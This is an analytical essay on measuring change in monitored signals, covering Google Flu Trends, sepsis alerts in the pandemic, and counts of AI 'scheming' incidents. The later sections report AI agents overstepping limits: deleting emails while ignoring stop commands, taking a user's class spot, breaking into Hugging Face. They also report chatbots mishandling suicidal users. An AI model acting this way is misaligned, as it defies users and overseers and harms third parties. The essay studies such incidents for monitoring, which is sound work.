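In April 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", began to spread in the United States, at a time of year when flu usually fades. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared ten seasons of Google's flu estimates with official records. They gave each series a seasonal baseline, set a threshold 1.96 standard deviations above it, and counted an epidemic as starting in the first of consecutive weeks over the threshold.

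By that rule, the national Flu Trends series never raised an alert for the spring wave. Its estimates stayed below the baseline from May to August and captured only 3% of the excess illness that doctors reported. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency visits, while the estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC (2011) traced much of the model's error to a change in what people searched for. Searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, made up 42% of the query volume in the original model, but during the pandemic people made fewer of them than past seasons would have predicted for the same amount of reported illness. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures but carried too little weight to correct the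 total. Cook and colleagues also suggest that people may use different words for flu in summer.

Doctor visits are also an imperfect measure of infections. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would raise the official figures even if infections did not increase. This change in reporting propensity may explain part of the gap, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap is thirtyfold or more.

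For this first wave, Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 between the estimates and official data, while the figure from Olson and colleagues works out at about 0.95. The difference probably comes from the two weeks around the start of May, which Cook and colleagues left out because of the enormous media attention. Neither number would have helped much, since correlation ignores scale, so estimates of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with true values of 10, 20 and 30.

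Google released a revised model in September 2009 that used about 160 queries, most of them more directly about flu. It matched the spring wave closely, as expected, since it was fitted to that wave. The autumn wave was a fairer test, where it detected about 74% of the national excess.

### Two seasons of overestimates

The next large error was in the opposite direction. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, the estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. *Google Disease Trends*, by Google engineers including Copeland and Romano, gives the figures for the worst stretch, along with what the same model would have estimated if refitted to data up to 2012.

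| Week starting | CDC figure | Flu Trends | Flu Trends, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% |

The search-based estimate climbed to more than twice the official figure after flu-like illness had peaked. Over the whole season, Olson and colleagues found 2.68 times as much excess illness in the national estimates as in the official data. The correlation between the two was still high, at about 0.95.

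Flu Trends also got the timing wrong. Under Olson and colleagues' rule, it put the start of the 2012–13 national epidemic eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late. It had also put the start eight weeks too early the season before. Someone watching only the searches could have mistaken this error for early warning, though Ginsberg and colleagues had promised just one or two weeks' warning.

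Flu was scarce in the week of 1 January 2012, and Google's estimate of 2.86% was about 64% above the CDC's 1.74%. Google considered this error small. At 1.13 percentage points, it was the largest before the 2012–13 season, but a year later the error was 6.04 points. An operator who tracked the error as a proportion would have seen a serious problem a year before the larger error made headlines.

### News coverage or changes to the search page

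Copeland and colleagues think heavy news coverage of a severe season led worried people to search about flu. Nature's *When Google got flu wrong* (2013) reports that outside researchers suspected the same thing, and mentions that New York declared a public-health emergency that January. The table fits this account, since searches rose while doctor visits fell.

Google had known since 2008 that news coverage could distort its search data, because searches for one of the system's secret queries rose as soon as the *New York Times* printed it. The system therefore included "spike detectors" to remove sudden jumps. Most spikes caused by news last three to seven days, so the engineers had designed the detectors for short bursts, and the detectors missed a surge that lasted all season.

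*The Parable of Google Flu* suggests a different cause for the errors of Flu Trends, which is that Google changed its search page. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Either change could have led the same number of sick people to make more flu searches. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published its list of queries and the researchers had to use a public tool to find similar ones.

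They also argue that a media panic can't explain errors that lasted two years, and that the 2009 model had stayed accurate through the panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. The first argument is good. The second is weaker than it looks, because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data from 2005–06 and the spring of 2009, so its estimates for those periods were not forecasts. The most likely explanation is that the search page caused a lasting bias and the news added a further surge in January 2013, but nobody outside Google could test this.

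The search-page explanation is the more awkward of the two for an AI company, because a chatbot that starts suggesting follow-up questions will change what its users type. That may change the flag rate even if the team monitoring it has changed nothing.

Regular refitting would have removed only about two-fifths of the error in the worst week, when the refitted version in the table still overshoots by 3.69 points. Cook and colleagues had said that Google would update the model every year, but by 2013 Google had not updated it since 2009, because it seemed to be working.

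### Adding late official data

A simple correction was available throughout. Flu Trends' errors persisted from week to week, so official figures that arrived two weeks late could still be used to estimate roughly how far off the current estimate was. For the week of 13 January 2013, Flu Trends estimated 10.56%, which was 6.04 points too high. Its estimate two weeks earlier had been 3.97 points too high. Subtracting 3.97 points from the current estimate gives 6.59%, which reduces the error to 2.07 points.

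Lazer and his co-authors used a more careful version, a regression that also allowed for the season. In *The Parable of Google Flu* they compared average errors over the years after the 2009 update:

| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Late CDC figures and the season | 0.311 |
| Both together | 0.232 |

Flu Trends alone was less accurate than old official data, but adding it to that data reduced the error by a quarter. The searches contained information about current flu that the drifting scale had hidden.

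Google changed the model again for 2013–14 and dampened queries that rose with news coverage. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. They worried that dampening would backfire in a season with both heavy coverage and a lot of flu. Using delayed official data again lowered the average error, from 0.211 to 0.085 points. Thirty weeks of national data were too few to rule out chance, but the improvement was statistically significant across the ten regions.

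Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of online outbreak surveillance. Later reanalyses mostly support the correction. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) used the previous three weeks of official data and estimates to correct the current estimate, which reduced the squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) found that adding Flu Trends to past flu levels cut the error by 16% to 53% on new data. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) found large gains for short-term forecasts but only marginal ones for the timing and height of a season's peak.

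All of these checks depend on outcome data that arrive a few weeks late, such as the CDC's flu figures. Most harms from a chatbot have no equivalent data.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by a health-records company, scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses reported getting far too many.

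In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression against alert counts. They used scores from four hospital systems between November 2019 and April 2020, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold score of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

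| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. The share rose more because the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the people who stayed home were mostly healthier than those still in hospital.

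The empty beds could explain only part of the rise. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, and the share would have risen from 9.4% to 14.4% with no extra alerts. The rest of the rise, to 20.5%, required another 410 alerts a day, which must have come from new patients or from existing patients who scored higher than before.

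The measure to watch depends on who is using it. A team that answers every alert in a hospital needs the total number of alerts, while the share of patients with alerts matters more to a nurse with five patients, who went from about one alert every two days to one a day. The share left its earlier range one week after the first case, a week before the total did. But that early movement came from falling patient numbers, so an engineer who took it as a sign of a fault would have misidentified the cause.

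### Sicker patients or a failing model

Wong and colleagues could not tell whether the patients were sicker or the model had become less accurate, because they compared alerts with the number of patients and not with sepsis diagnoses. They list this as a limitation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9 in 100 patients had an alert before the pandemic, and 2 of those alerts were right. The number of alerts per 100 patients then rises to 21. If sepsis has become seven times as common, 14 of the 21 could be right. If COVID-19 is causing fevers and fast breathing that only resemble sepsis, there might still be only 2 correct alerts. The alert count is the same in both cases. Reviewing 50 alerts would have been enough to tell them apart, because doctors would expect to find about 33 correct alerts in the first case and about 5 in the second.

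Alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals, while the changes at smaller ones varied. A shared software fault would probably have affected the hospitals more evenly, so the pattern suggests that the cause was a change in the patients. It doesn't show whether the alerts were correct. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, since many hospitals' sepsis procedures are designed for bacterial infections and COVID-19 is viral.

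Later writers have sometimes left out this uncertainty. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review, states that a widely used sepsis system had to be deactivated in the pandemic because it "could not adapt to changing patient demographics". The 24-hospital study doesn't establish this, though it may be true. Hospitals can have a good reason to pause alerts even if the system has no such problem. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, told the University of Michigan, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

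Such a model can be checked against diagnoses. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the same Epic model over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The comparison needs some care, because treatment prompted by an alert may prevent the outcome that the model predicted.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, the model missed one more of the 11 people with sepsis than it had among the earlier patients and wrongly flagged seven more of the other 89, so it raised six more alerts overall. Without the diagnoses, this increase would look like the model was catching more sepsis in a sicker group of patients, when it was catching fewer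 cases.

Researchers studying clinical models have since paid more attention to change over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) evaluates models for several conditions, including sepsis and delirium, across different hospitals. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses how to find and correct the shifts that do damage.

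### Changed behaviour and changed patients

In the flu case, much the same population began to behave differently. A given share of flu searches corresponded to less illness in 2013 than it had before, which was concept shift for the Flu Trends equation. In the sepsis case, the hospitals had different patients. This was only covariate shift if the model remained as accurate as before for each kind of patient, but it was also concept shift if a fever and fast breathing now indicated a different likelihood of sepsis.

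Reweighting to a fixed mix of patients could help with the sepsis alerts, if hospitals separated out surgical patients and perhaps also separated new arrivals from people already on the ward. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that a sepsis model's scores reached the alert threshold 13.6% of the time in a patient's first two hours, but only 1.7% to 2.9% of the time after that. More admissions could therefore raise the alert rate even if patients were no sicker than usual.

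Reweighting wouldn't have corrected Flu Trends, because a healthy person frightened by the news and a sick person may type the same words, and the search log doesn't show which of them is sick. Reweighting also fails for an entirely new group. In January 2020, no hospital had a normal alert rate for COVID-19 patients. A company that opens its chatbot to a new kind of user has the same problem until it has checked some of those users' conversations by hand.

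## Public reports compared with growth in use and attention

Researchers outside the AI companies mostly have to count the incidents that people describe in public. To allow for growth in use and attention, they can compare the count with a second rising quantity, such as the number of users or the number of posts about AI. The comparison helps only if the growth in use and attention that raises the count also raises the second quantity.

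### Collecting incidents from X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The project looks for *scheming*, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its user or developer did not intend. It also counts behaviour that is covert or misaligned but not both, which it calls "scheming-related". Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes a mild case from an Australian gym, where a member's AI agent (a program that takes actions as well as answering questions) removed someone else from the waiting list for a class so that its user could have the place.

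The project's method comes from *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 in four steps.

1. They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that named an AI product, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. This gave 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model removed the posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. It had instructions to keep doubtful ones, and 183,420 posts remained.
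3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour is a likelier explanation than an ordinary mistake. Only 895 posts reached it.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 posts are those that passed a deliberately lenient filter, though the paper's summary calls them "transcripts". About one in 205 contained good evidence.

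To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. That is respectable, but 52 posts are too few to measure a small false positive rate, and even a small rate matters a lot when real cases are this rare. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 posts would be mistakes. But these mistakes would grow roughly in step with the number of posts, making a rise in real incidents look smaller.

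Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. A slightly more generous scoring model could therefore raise the total a good deal.

Merging duplicates reduced the count substantially. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored her commands to stop. This one story produced 112 posts, an eighth of those that scored 5 or more. The merging also missed some duplicates. The researchers split a group of five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although their own descriptions list two deletions, a later report of each, and a round-up of several agents' mistakes. A few extra incidents hardly affect a total of 698, but the example shows that an old event can be counted again months later when somebody brings it up.

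### A fivefold rise in five months

Shaffer Shane and co-authors compared the first 32 days with the last 32. They used two other series from X as a baseline for the growth.

| Series | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts discussing scheming (those that passed the filter) | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

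The paper's appendix gives 1.39-fold growth for the negative posts, while the totals in the table give 1.27-fold. The difference may come from averaging the days differently. Incidents grew far faster than either figure.

Chance variation can't explain the rise. The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test to compare every day in the first period with every day in the last. The later day had more incidents in about 99% of the 1,024 pairs, and the probability of a gap that large by chance is around five in a trillion. They also fitted a regression to all 152 days, which put the growth at 47% a month. When they added the daily volumes of both kinds of post, the remaining growth was about 27% a month, or about 2.6-fold over the four months between the two periods. This growth was still statistically significant, though less strongly (p = 0.006), in a version of the regression that allowed for incidents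 clustering on some days.

These tests establish that the number of reported incidents rose, and rose faster than discussion on X about AI. They can't show whether exposure, the harm rate or reporting propensity caused the increase.

### Posts are a poor measure of agent use

The relevant exposure is the amount of work people hand over to AI agents, since an agent can delete a database only if someone has given it access to one. The number of posts on X doesn't measure this, because people also complain about AI over its politics, its pictures or their jobs. Negative posts could stay level while agent use triples, or double because of a row about AI art.

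If the growth in posts discussing scheming captures the growth in reporting, then people's greater readiness to report accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the 4.9-fold rise. The change in the rate of misbehaviour per task then depends on how much agent use grew, which nobody outside the companies knows.

| Growth in agent use over the period | Implied change in misbehaviour per task |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 times as high |
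| Doubled | 1.4 times as high |
| Tripled | About the same |
| Quadrupled | About 30% lower |

A tripling is plausible. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, so it can hardly have contributed to the first 32 days, yet it was behind the most widely reported incident in the study. The paper lists eight other releases over the same five months, most of them models suited to agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that wider use of agents, heavier use of them or changes in reporting could each explain the rise. They add that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require counting the interactions in which it could have schemed but didn't.

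Posts discussing scheming are a better guide to attention than negative posts in general, since a news story about a deceitful chatbot should raise their number. But if agents do misbehave more, people will discuss scheming more, so dividing incidents by these posts removes some of the real increase. The ratio can also rise without any change in the agents. An incident needs a screenshot or a transcript to reach a score of 5, and developers who had read about the deleted emails may have become more careful to save one. The ratio rose from 0.21% to 0.61%, and the researchers accept that better evidence from users could be part of the reason.

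The Observatory may already have a better comparator, because its scoring model also marks posts that show ordinary mistakes, such as an agent misreading an instruction and breaking a program. The number of screenshots of coding agents' ordinary mistakes, like the number of reported incidents, should depend on how many people use agents and how readily they post about them. If both had risen about fivefold, the most likely explanation would be growth in use and reporting. But if newer models make fewer ordinary mistakes, the comparator would grow too slowly, and scheming would seem to have increased more than it had.

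None of this affects the paper's other main finding, that behaviour previously seen mostly in laboratory tests also occurs in normal use. A handful of authentic transcripts is enough to show that. The researchers concede that a transcript can be fake and that a deleted folder may reflect incompetence rather than a hidden aim, but these doubts concern individual cases and can be assessed without a denominator such as total use.

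### The July 2026 count

At the end of August 2026, the Observatory shared new figures with the *Guardian*. It had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Eastern Eye adds that the total for 2026 had passed 1,600. A short item on the small website 0dev, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives more exact figures of 306 incidents in July, an increase of 93.67%, and a running total of 1,664. This would put June at 158, but the exact figures are less certain than the rounded ones.

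Incidents arrived no faster in July than in February and early March, although July may have been the highest calendar month. July had 306 incidents, or 9.9 a day, compared with 319 in the last 32 days of the earlier study, or 10.0 a day.

June was unusually quiet. If the total of 1,664 covers January to July 2026, the five months before June averaged 240 incidents each. The size of July's rise depends heavily on the baseline, since July was 94% above June but only about 28% above that average. An alert system that compares each month with the one before would react strongly to July, mainly because June was low. Chance alone doesn't explain the difference between June and July, because the gap of 148 incidents is about seven times what random variation in such counts would typically produce.

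Another event in July could also have affected public reports. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's later incident report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. Companies also released new models that month, which may have changed how agents behaved and how many people used them.

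The break-in was especially likely to affect this count. The Observatory depends on people noticing an incident, recognising that it matters and posting it on X. Software developers posted most of this year's cases, and they are also the people most likely to have followed the news about Hugging Face. In late July, a developer might have posted a screenshot of an agent ignoring an instruction that they would not have bothered to report in June.

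The five-month study compared its incidents with other posts, but Eastern Eye gives no such comparison for July, and neither do the figures in the other two accounts. One would have been easy to supply, because the Observatory's method produces a count of posts discussing scheming as a by-product. If the number of these posts also nearly doubled between June and July, incidents per post stayed about the same. If it grew by only a fifth, incidents per post rose by about 60%, and attention would be a much weaker explanation for the increase in incidents.

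Daily counts would also help. The news about Hugging Face can't have caused an increase that began before 16 July, so a rise in the first week of July would point to another cause. A jump in the days after 16 July would be harder to interpret, but researchers could check whether the new posts described recent events or older ones that people had remembered.

The Observatory also says that a growing proportion of incidents fall into its higher severity classes because of the degree of deception or misalignment. This is somewhat better evidence than the total, because if twice as many people post the same range of incidents, the total doubles but the proportion of severe ones does not change. The proportion could still rise without a change in the systems if alarming news prompts people to share their most alarming examples, or if people give agents more important jobs. Most of the recorded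 incidents did no significant harm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news articles and uses language models to classify them. The monitor has since classified coverage of the July figure as an AI incident in its own right, in an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. Citing a rise in the OECD monitor as independent support for the Observatory's rise would therefore count some of the same reports twice.

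### Estimating use separately from harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) handle growth in use more systematically in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, then check which grew faster.

The analyst first writes a monitoring question with four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event that can be counted, and a timeframe. It takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The analyst must therefore define what counts as exposure. For self-harm, exposure could mean all conversations with chatbots or only those in which someone seeks help with suicidal thoughts. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions if people start to use chatbots differently.

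Each estimate then receives a tier according to its evidence.

| Tier | Basis of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Vehicle crash filings |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Census data multiplied by a survey's rate of exposure to scams |
| 3 | A range from experts | A panel's highest and lowest plausible figures |
| 4 | None | The experts disagree, or their range is wider than a hundredfold |

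The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. Tier 4 is an acceptable answer, since it shows that nobody has the necessary data. The directions of the two trends determine which of four trajectories applies, or the result is "Unclassifiable" if either trend is too uncertain.

| | Exposure falls | Exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rises** | Concentrating | Escalating |
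| **Harm per exposure falls** | Receding | Mitigating |

Mengesha and colleagues warn that the label "Mitigating" can mislead, because total harm may still be growing, and recommend reading it together with the underlying estimates.

Incident databases provide only a minimum for the harm. In the framework's main example, on chatbots and self-harm, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The database tool put the number of harmful events at 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of this increase came from two general reports. One was OpenAI's own statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the company's decision to publish it raised the count by several orders of magnitude.

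The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit that newspapers cover for months can appear as many separate events.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The monitoring question for this example is how many conversations there are per year in which someone in the United States seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. No source provides a count of such conversations, so Mengesha and co-authors built a Tier 2 estimate in three steps.

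1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users (140 million in January 2024, about 850 million in December 2025), assumed that 18% were American, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The result was about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
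3. They multiplied by the share of bad answers, which they took from OpenAI's tests of successive models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm rose 1.7-fold and exposure threefold. The share of relevant conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, so the classification is "Mitigating".

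The second step uses the same 0.15% for every week of both years. This assumes that American users were as likely to talk to a chatbot about suicide in January 2024 as in December 2025, so it leaves out the change in behaviour that a monitor would need to detect. The share in 2024 may well have been lower, because OpenAI reported growth in requests for personal advice. It could also have been higher, if newer users mostly wanted help with homework. The table keeps 0.15% for 2025 and varies the share for 2024.

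| Share in 2024 | Relevant conversations, 2024 → 2025 | Harmful conversations, 2024 → 2025 | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 2.7m → 12m (4.5-fold) | 1.6m → 4m (2.5-fold) | 60% → 33% |
| 0.15% | 4m → 12m (3-fold) | 2.4m → 4m (1.7-fold) | 60% → 33% |
| 0.20% | 5.3m → 12m (2.25-fold) | 3.2m → 4m (1.25-fold) | 60% → 33% |

The estimated growth in harm varies by a factor of two, but harm per exposure, in the last column, stays the same because exposure and harm are both calculated from the same share, which cancels in the division. An error in the 0.15% would therefore not change the "mitigating" label, but only because the entire improvement comes from the third step, the share of bad answers. If that share had stayed at 60%, the calculation would have shown no change in harm per exposure, whatever users did.

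The researchers argue that a comparison between periods is more robust than either estimate alone, because a stable bias affects both periods and cancels. If OpenAI's classifier always misses half of the relevant conversations, for instance, the trend is unaffected. But a bias that changes with use doesn't cancel, and the bias clearly could have changed here. ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so OpenAI's figures had to represent a growing number of people who used other chatbots. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with them, may have a quite different share of bad answers.

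Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. Based on the paper's inputs, there were about 1.6 million relevant conversations in December 2025, of which 8%, or roughly 130,000, were harmful. The monthly average for 2024 was 200,000. If these inputs are right, the monthly number of harmful conversations had fallen below its 2024 average by the end of 2025, even though the yearly total rose. Mengesha's team lists as a limitation that the framework misses a spike and reversal within a period.

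### How firm is "Mitigating"?

To express the uncertainty, the researchers attached a factor to each estimate. They chose 2 for harm, which means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate, and 1.5 for exposure. A computer then draws random values for harm (*H*) and exposure (*E*) in both years and calculates the change in harm per exposure:

ln[(*H*₂/*H*₁) / (*E*₂/*E*₁)]

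A negative result means each relevant conversation has become safer. A change of less than about 5% in either direction counts as flat, and so does an equally small change in exposure. With the estimates above, the expression averages −0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.58, so the estimated improvement is only about one standard deviation from no change.

The paper reports weights of 58.6% for "Mitigating", 9.8% for "Escalating" and 31.6% for "Unclassifiable". Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell in about 82% of the random draws, while harm per exposure rose in about 14%. The weights for "Mitigating" and "Escalating" are lower than these shares because the researchers reduce them when the draws disagree about direction. They subtract the 14% from the 82%, divide the result (roughly 69%) between the two trajectories in proportion to their draws, and assign the rest of the total weight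 to "Unclassifiable". This is a sensible precaution against overconfidence, but the 58.6% isn't the probability that chatbots became safer.

The simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a share of bad answers. If the estimated number of American users is 30% too high, both figures are 30% too high, and the error cancels when harm is divided by exposure. Independent draws don't let it cancel, so they overstate this part of the uncertainty.

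The larger risk of error is in the share of bad answers. The estimate uses OpenAI's test conversations, which were designed to be difficult and on which bad answers fell from 60% to 8%. The company's clinicians found a smaller relative fall, of 52%. Applying their figure from August 2025 onwards, which is generous because the new model arrived only in October, gives about 5.2 million harmful conversations for 2025 instead of 4 million. The same simulation then puts "Mitigating" at about 33% and "Unclassifiable" at about 55%, so the result for all American chatbots depends on which of OpenAI's measurements the analyst uses.

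### When nobody knows the exposure

Deliberate attacks are even harder to assess because attackers don't publish how often they try. The framework's result for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms was "Unclassifiable". In the breach reports that the telecoms company Verizon compiles from many contributors, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 one year to 50 the next, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. Verizon's contributors change every year, and most of the breached firms were of unknown size, so the fall probably reflects a change in who sent in data.

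The result for investment scams that use deepfakes, meaning fake video, images or voices made with AI, was also "Unclassifiable". The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. At that rate, 48,000 complaints correspond to a million victims. If the share who complain had risen to 7.3% in 2025, the same number of victims would have produced 73,000 complaints. About 4,400 of the 2025 investment complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's report for that year was the first with a section on AI, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Victims can also mention AI only if they realise that the scammers used it.

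## Incident counts tested against mandatory crash records

Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI for which outsiders can count both the harm and the exposure. Companies that test them on California's roads must report their collisions and mileage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on press coverage. The two records barely agreed, partly because of how the researchers compared them. They also applied their method to deepfakes, for which no official count exists.

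### Three adjustments and six phases

The researchers adjust the monthly number of incidents in three steps, hoping to isolate the harm rate.

1. They correct for reporting delay. Recent months look quiet because some of their incidents haven't reached the database yet, so the researchers divide each recent count by the share of incidents that should have arrived by now, judging by past delays. If that share is 40% and the database has 4 incidents for last month, the estimate is 10.
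2. They divide by exposure. For cars this means miles driven, and for deepfakes the popularity of free face-swapping and voice-cloning software.
3. They estimate how many incidents to expect at a given level of public attention, which they measure with Google searches, and keep the difference between the actual and expected numbers.

Abraham and colleagues applied only part of this method to the car data. They skipped the attention step because they consider bursts of coverage too short to bias the series. Their mileage figures cover 48 of the 128 months, and the delay correction affects only the last six.

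They then assign each month to one of six phases, modelled on the stages of an epidemic.

| Phase | Risk level | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents | – |
| Rare and mitigated | Low | Flat or falling |
| Rare occurrence | Low | Rising |
| Endemic and mitigated | Middle | Flat or falling |
| Endemic and unmitigated | High | Flat or falling |
| Rapid expansion | Any | Rising |

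The risk level is the month's distance from the series' own average, in standard deviations. For cars, the researchers set the limits for "low" and "high" at 0.3 standard deviations below and above the average. A trend counts as rising if its three-month slope is above 0.05. The rules use no information about safety measures, so "mitigated" does not mean that anyone has brought the harm under control.

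These rules work badly for rare events. The database has about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so any month with an incident is above average and the two "rare" phases can never occur. The counts 0, 1 and 1 in successive months have a slope of 0.5, ten times the threshold for a rising trend.

A month with one incident is a little under 0.5 standard deviations above the average. With the stated limit of 0.3, such months would count as "endemic and unmitigated" unless the trend was rising. In the researchers' sensitivity check, 30% of all months fall in that phase for any limit below 0.5. In their main results only 10% do, which matches a limit of 0.5. They cite the 10% as evidence that self-driving incidents never settled at a high level, so this conclusion depends on how the rules classify months with a single incident.

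### Hidden states and breakpoints

Abraham and colleagues also used two methods for detecting changes in a series without fixed limits. A *hidden Markov model* assumes that each month belongs to one of several unobserved states. Each state has its own typical count and spread, and its own probabilities of continuing or changing to each of the other states. An algorithm adjusts these values to make the observed counts as likely as possible, then estimates the probability of each state in each month. Because states tend to persist, the estimate for a month also depends on the months around it. Three incidents are therefore more likely to indicate a high-risk state in a busy year than in a quiet decade, when they may be a fluke.

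The researchers gave the model six states to match their six phases, but the monthly count took only five values, from 0 to 4. The fitted states were centred on whole numbers with a spread of about 0.05 incidents, so the model was only relabelling the counts. The researchers acknowledge this in an appendix and recommend a model designed for counts.

*PELT*, short for pruned exact linear time, divides a series into segments and gives each segment its own average. It chooses the breaks that minimise

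**squared distances from the segment averages + penalty × number of breaks**

For the counts 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 with no break, the average is 2 and the squared distances from it add up to 8. A break in the middle reduces that sum to 0 but adds one penalty. PELT would accept this break with the penalty of 2.43 that Abraham and colleagues used for cars, but would treat the whole series as steady with a penalty of 9. "Pruned" refers to a shortcut that discards breaks that can't belong to the best solution.

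PELT gives no probability that chance alone produced a break. The researchers also tuned the penalty for cars by how well the breaks matched known events, so a match with those events is weak evidence.

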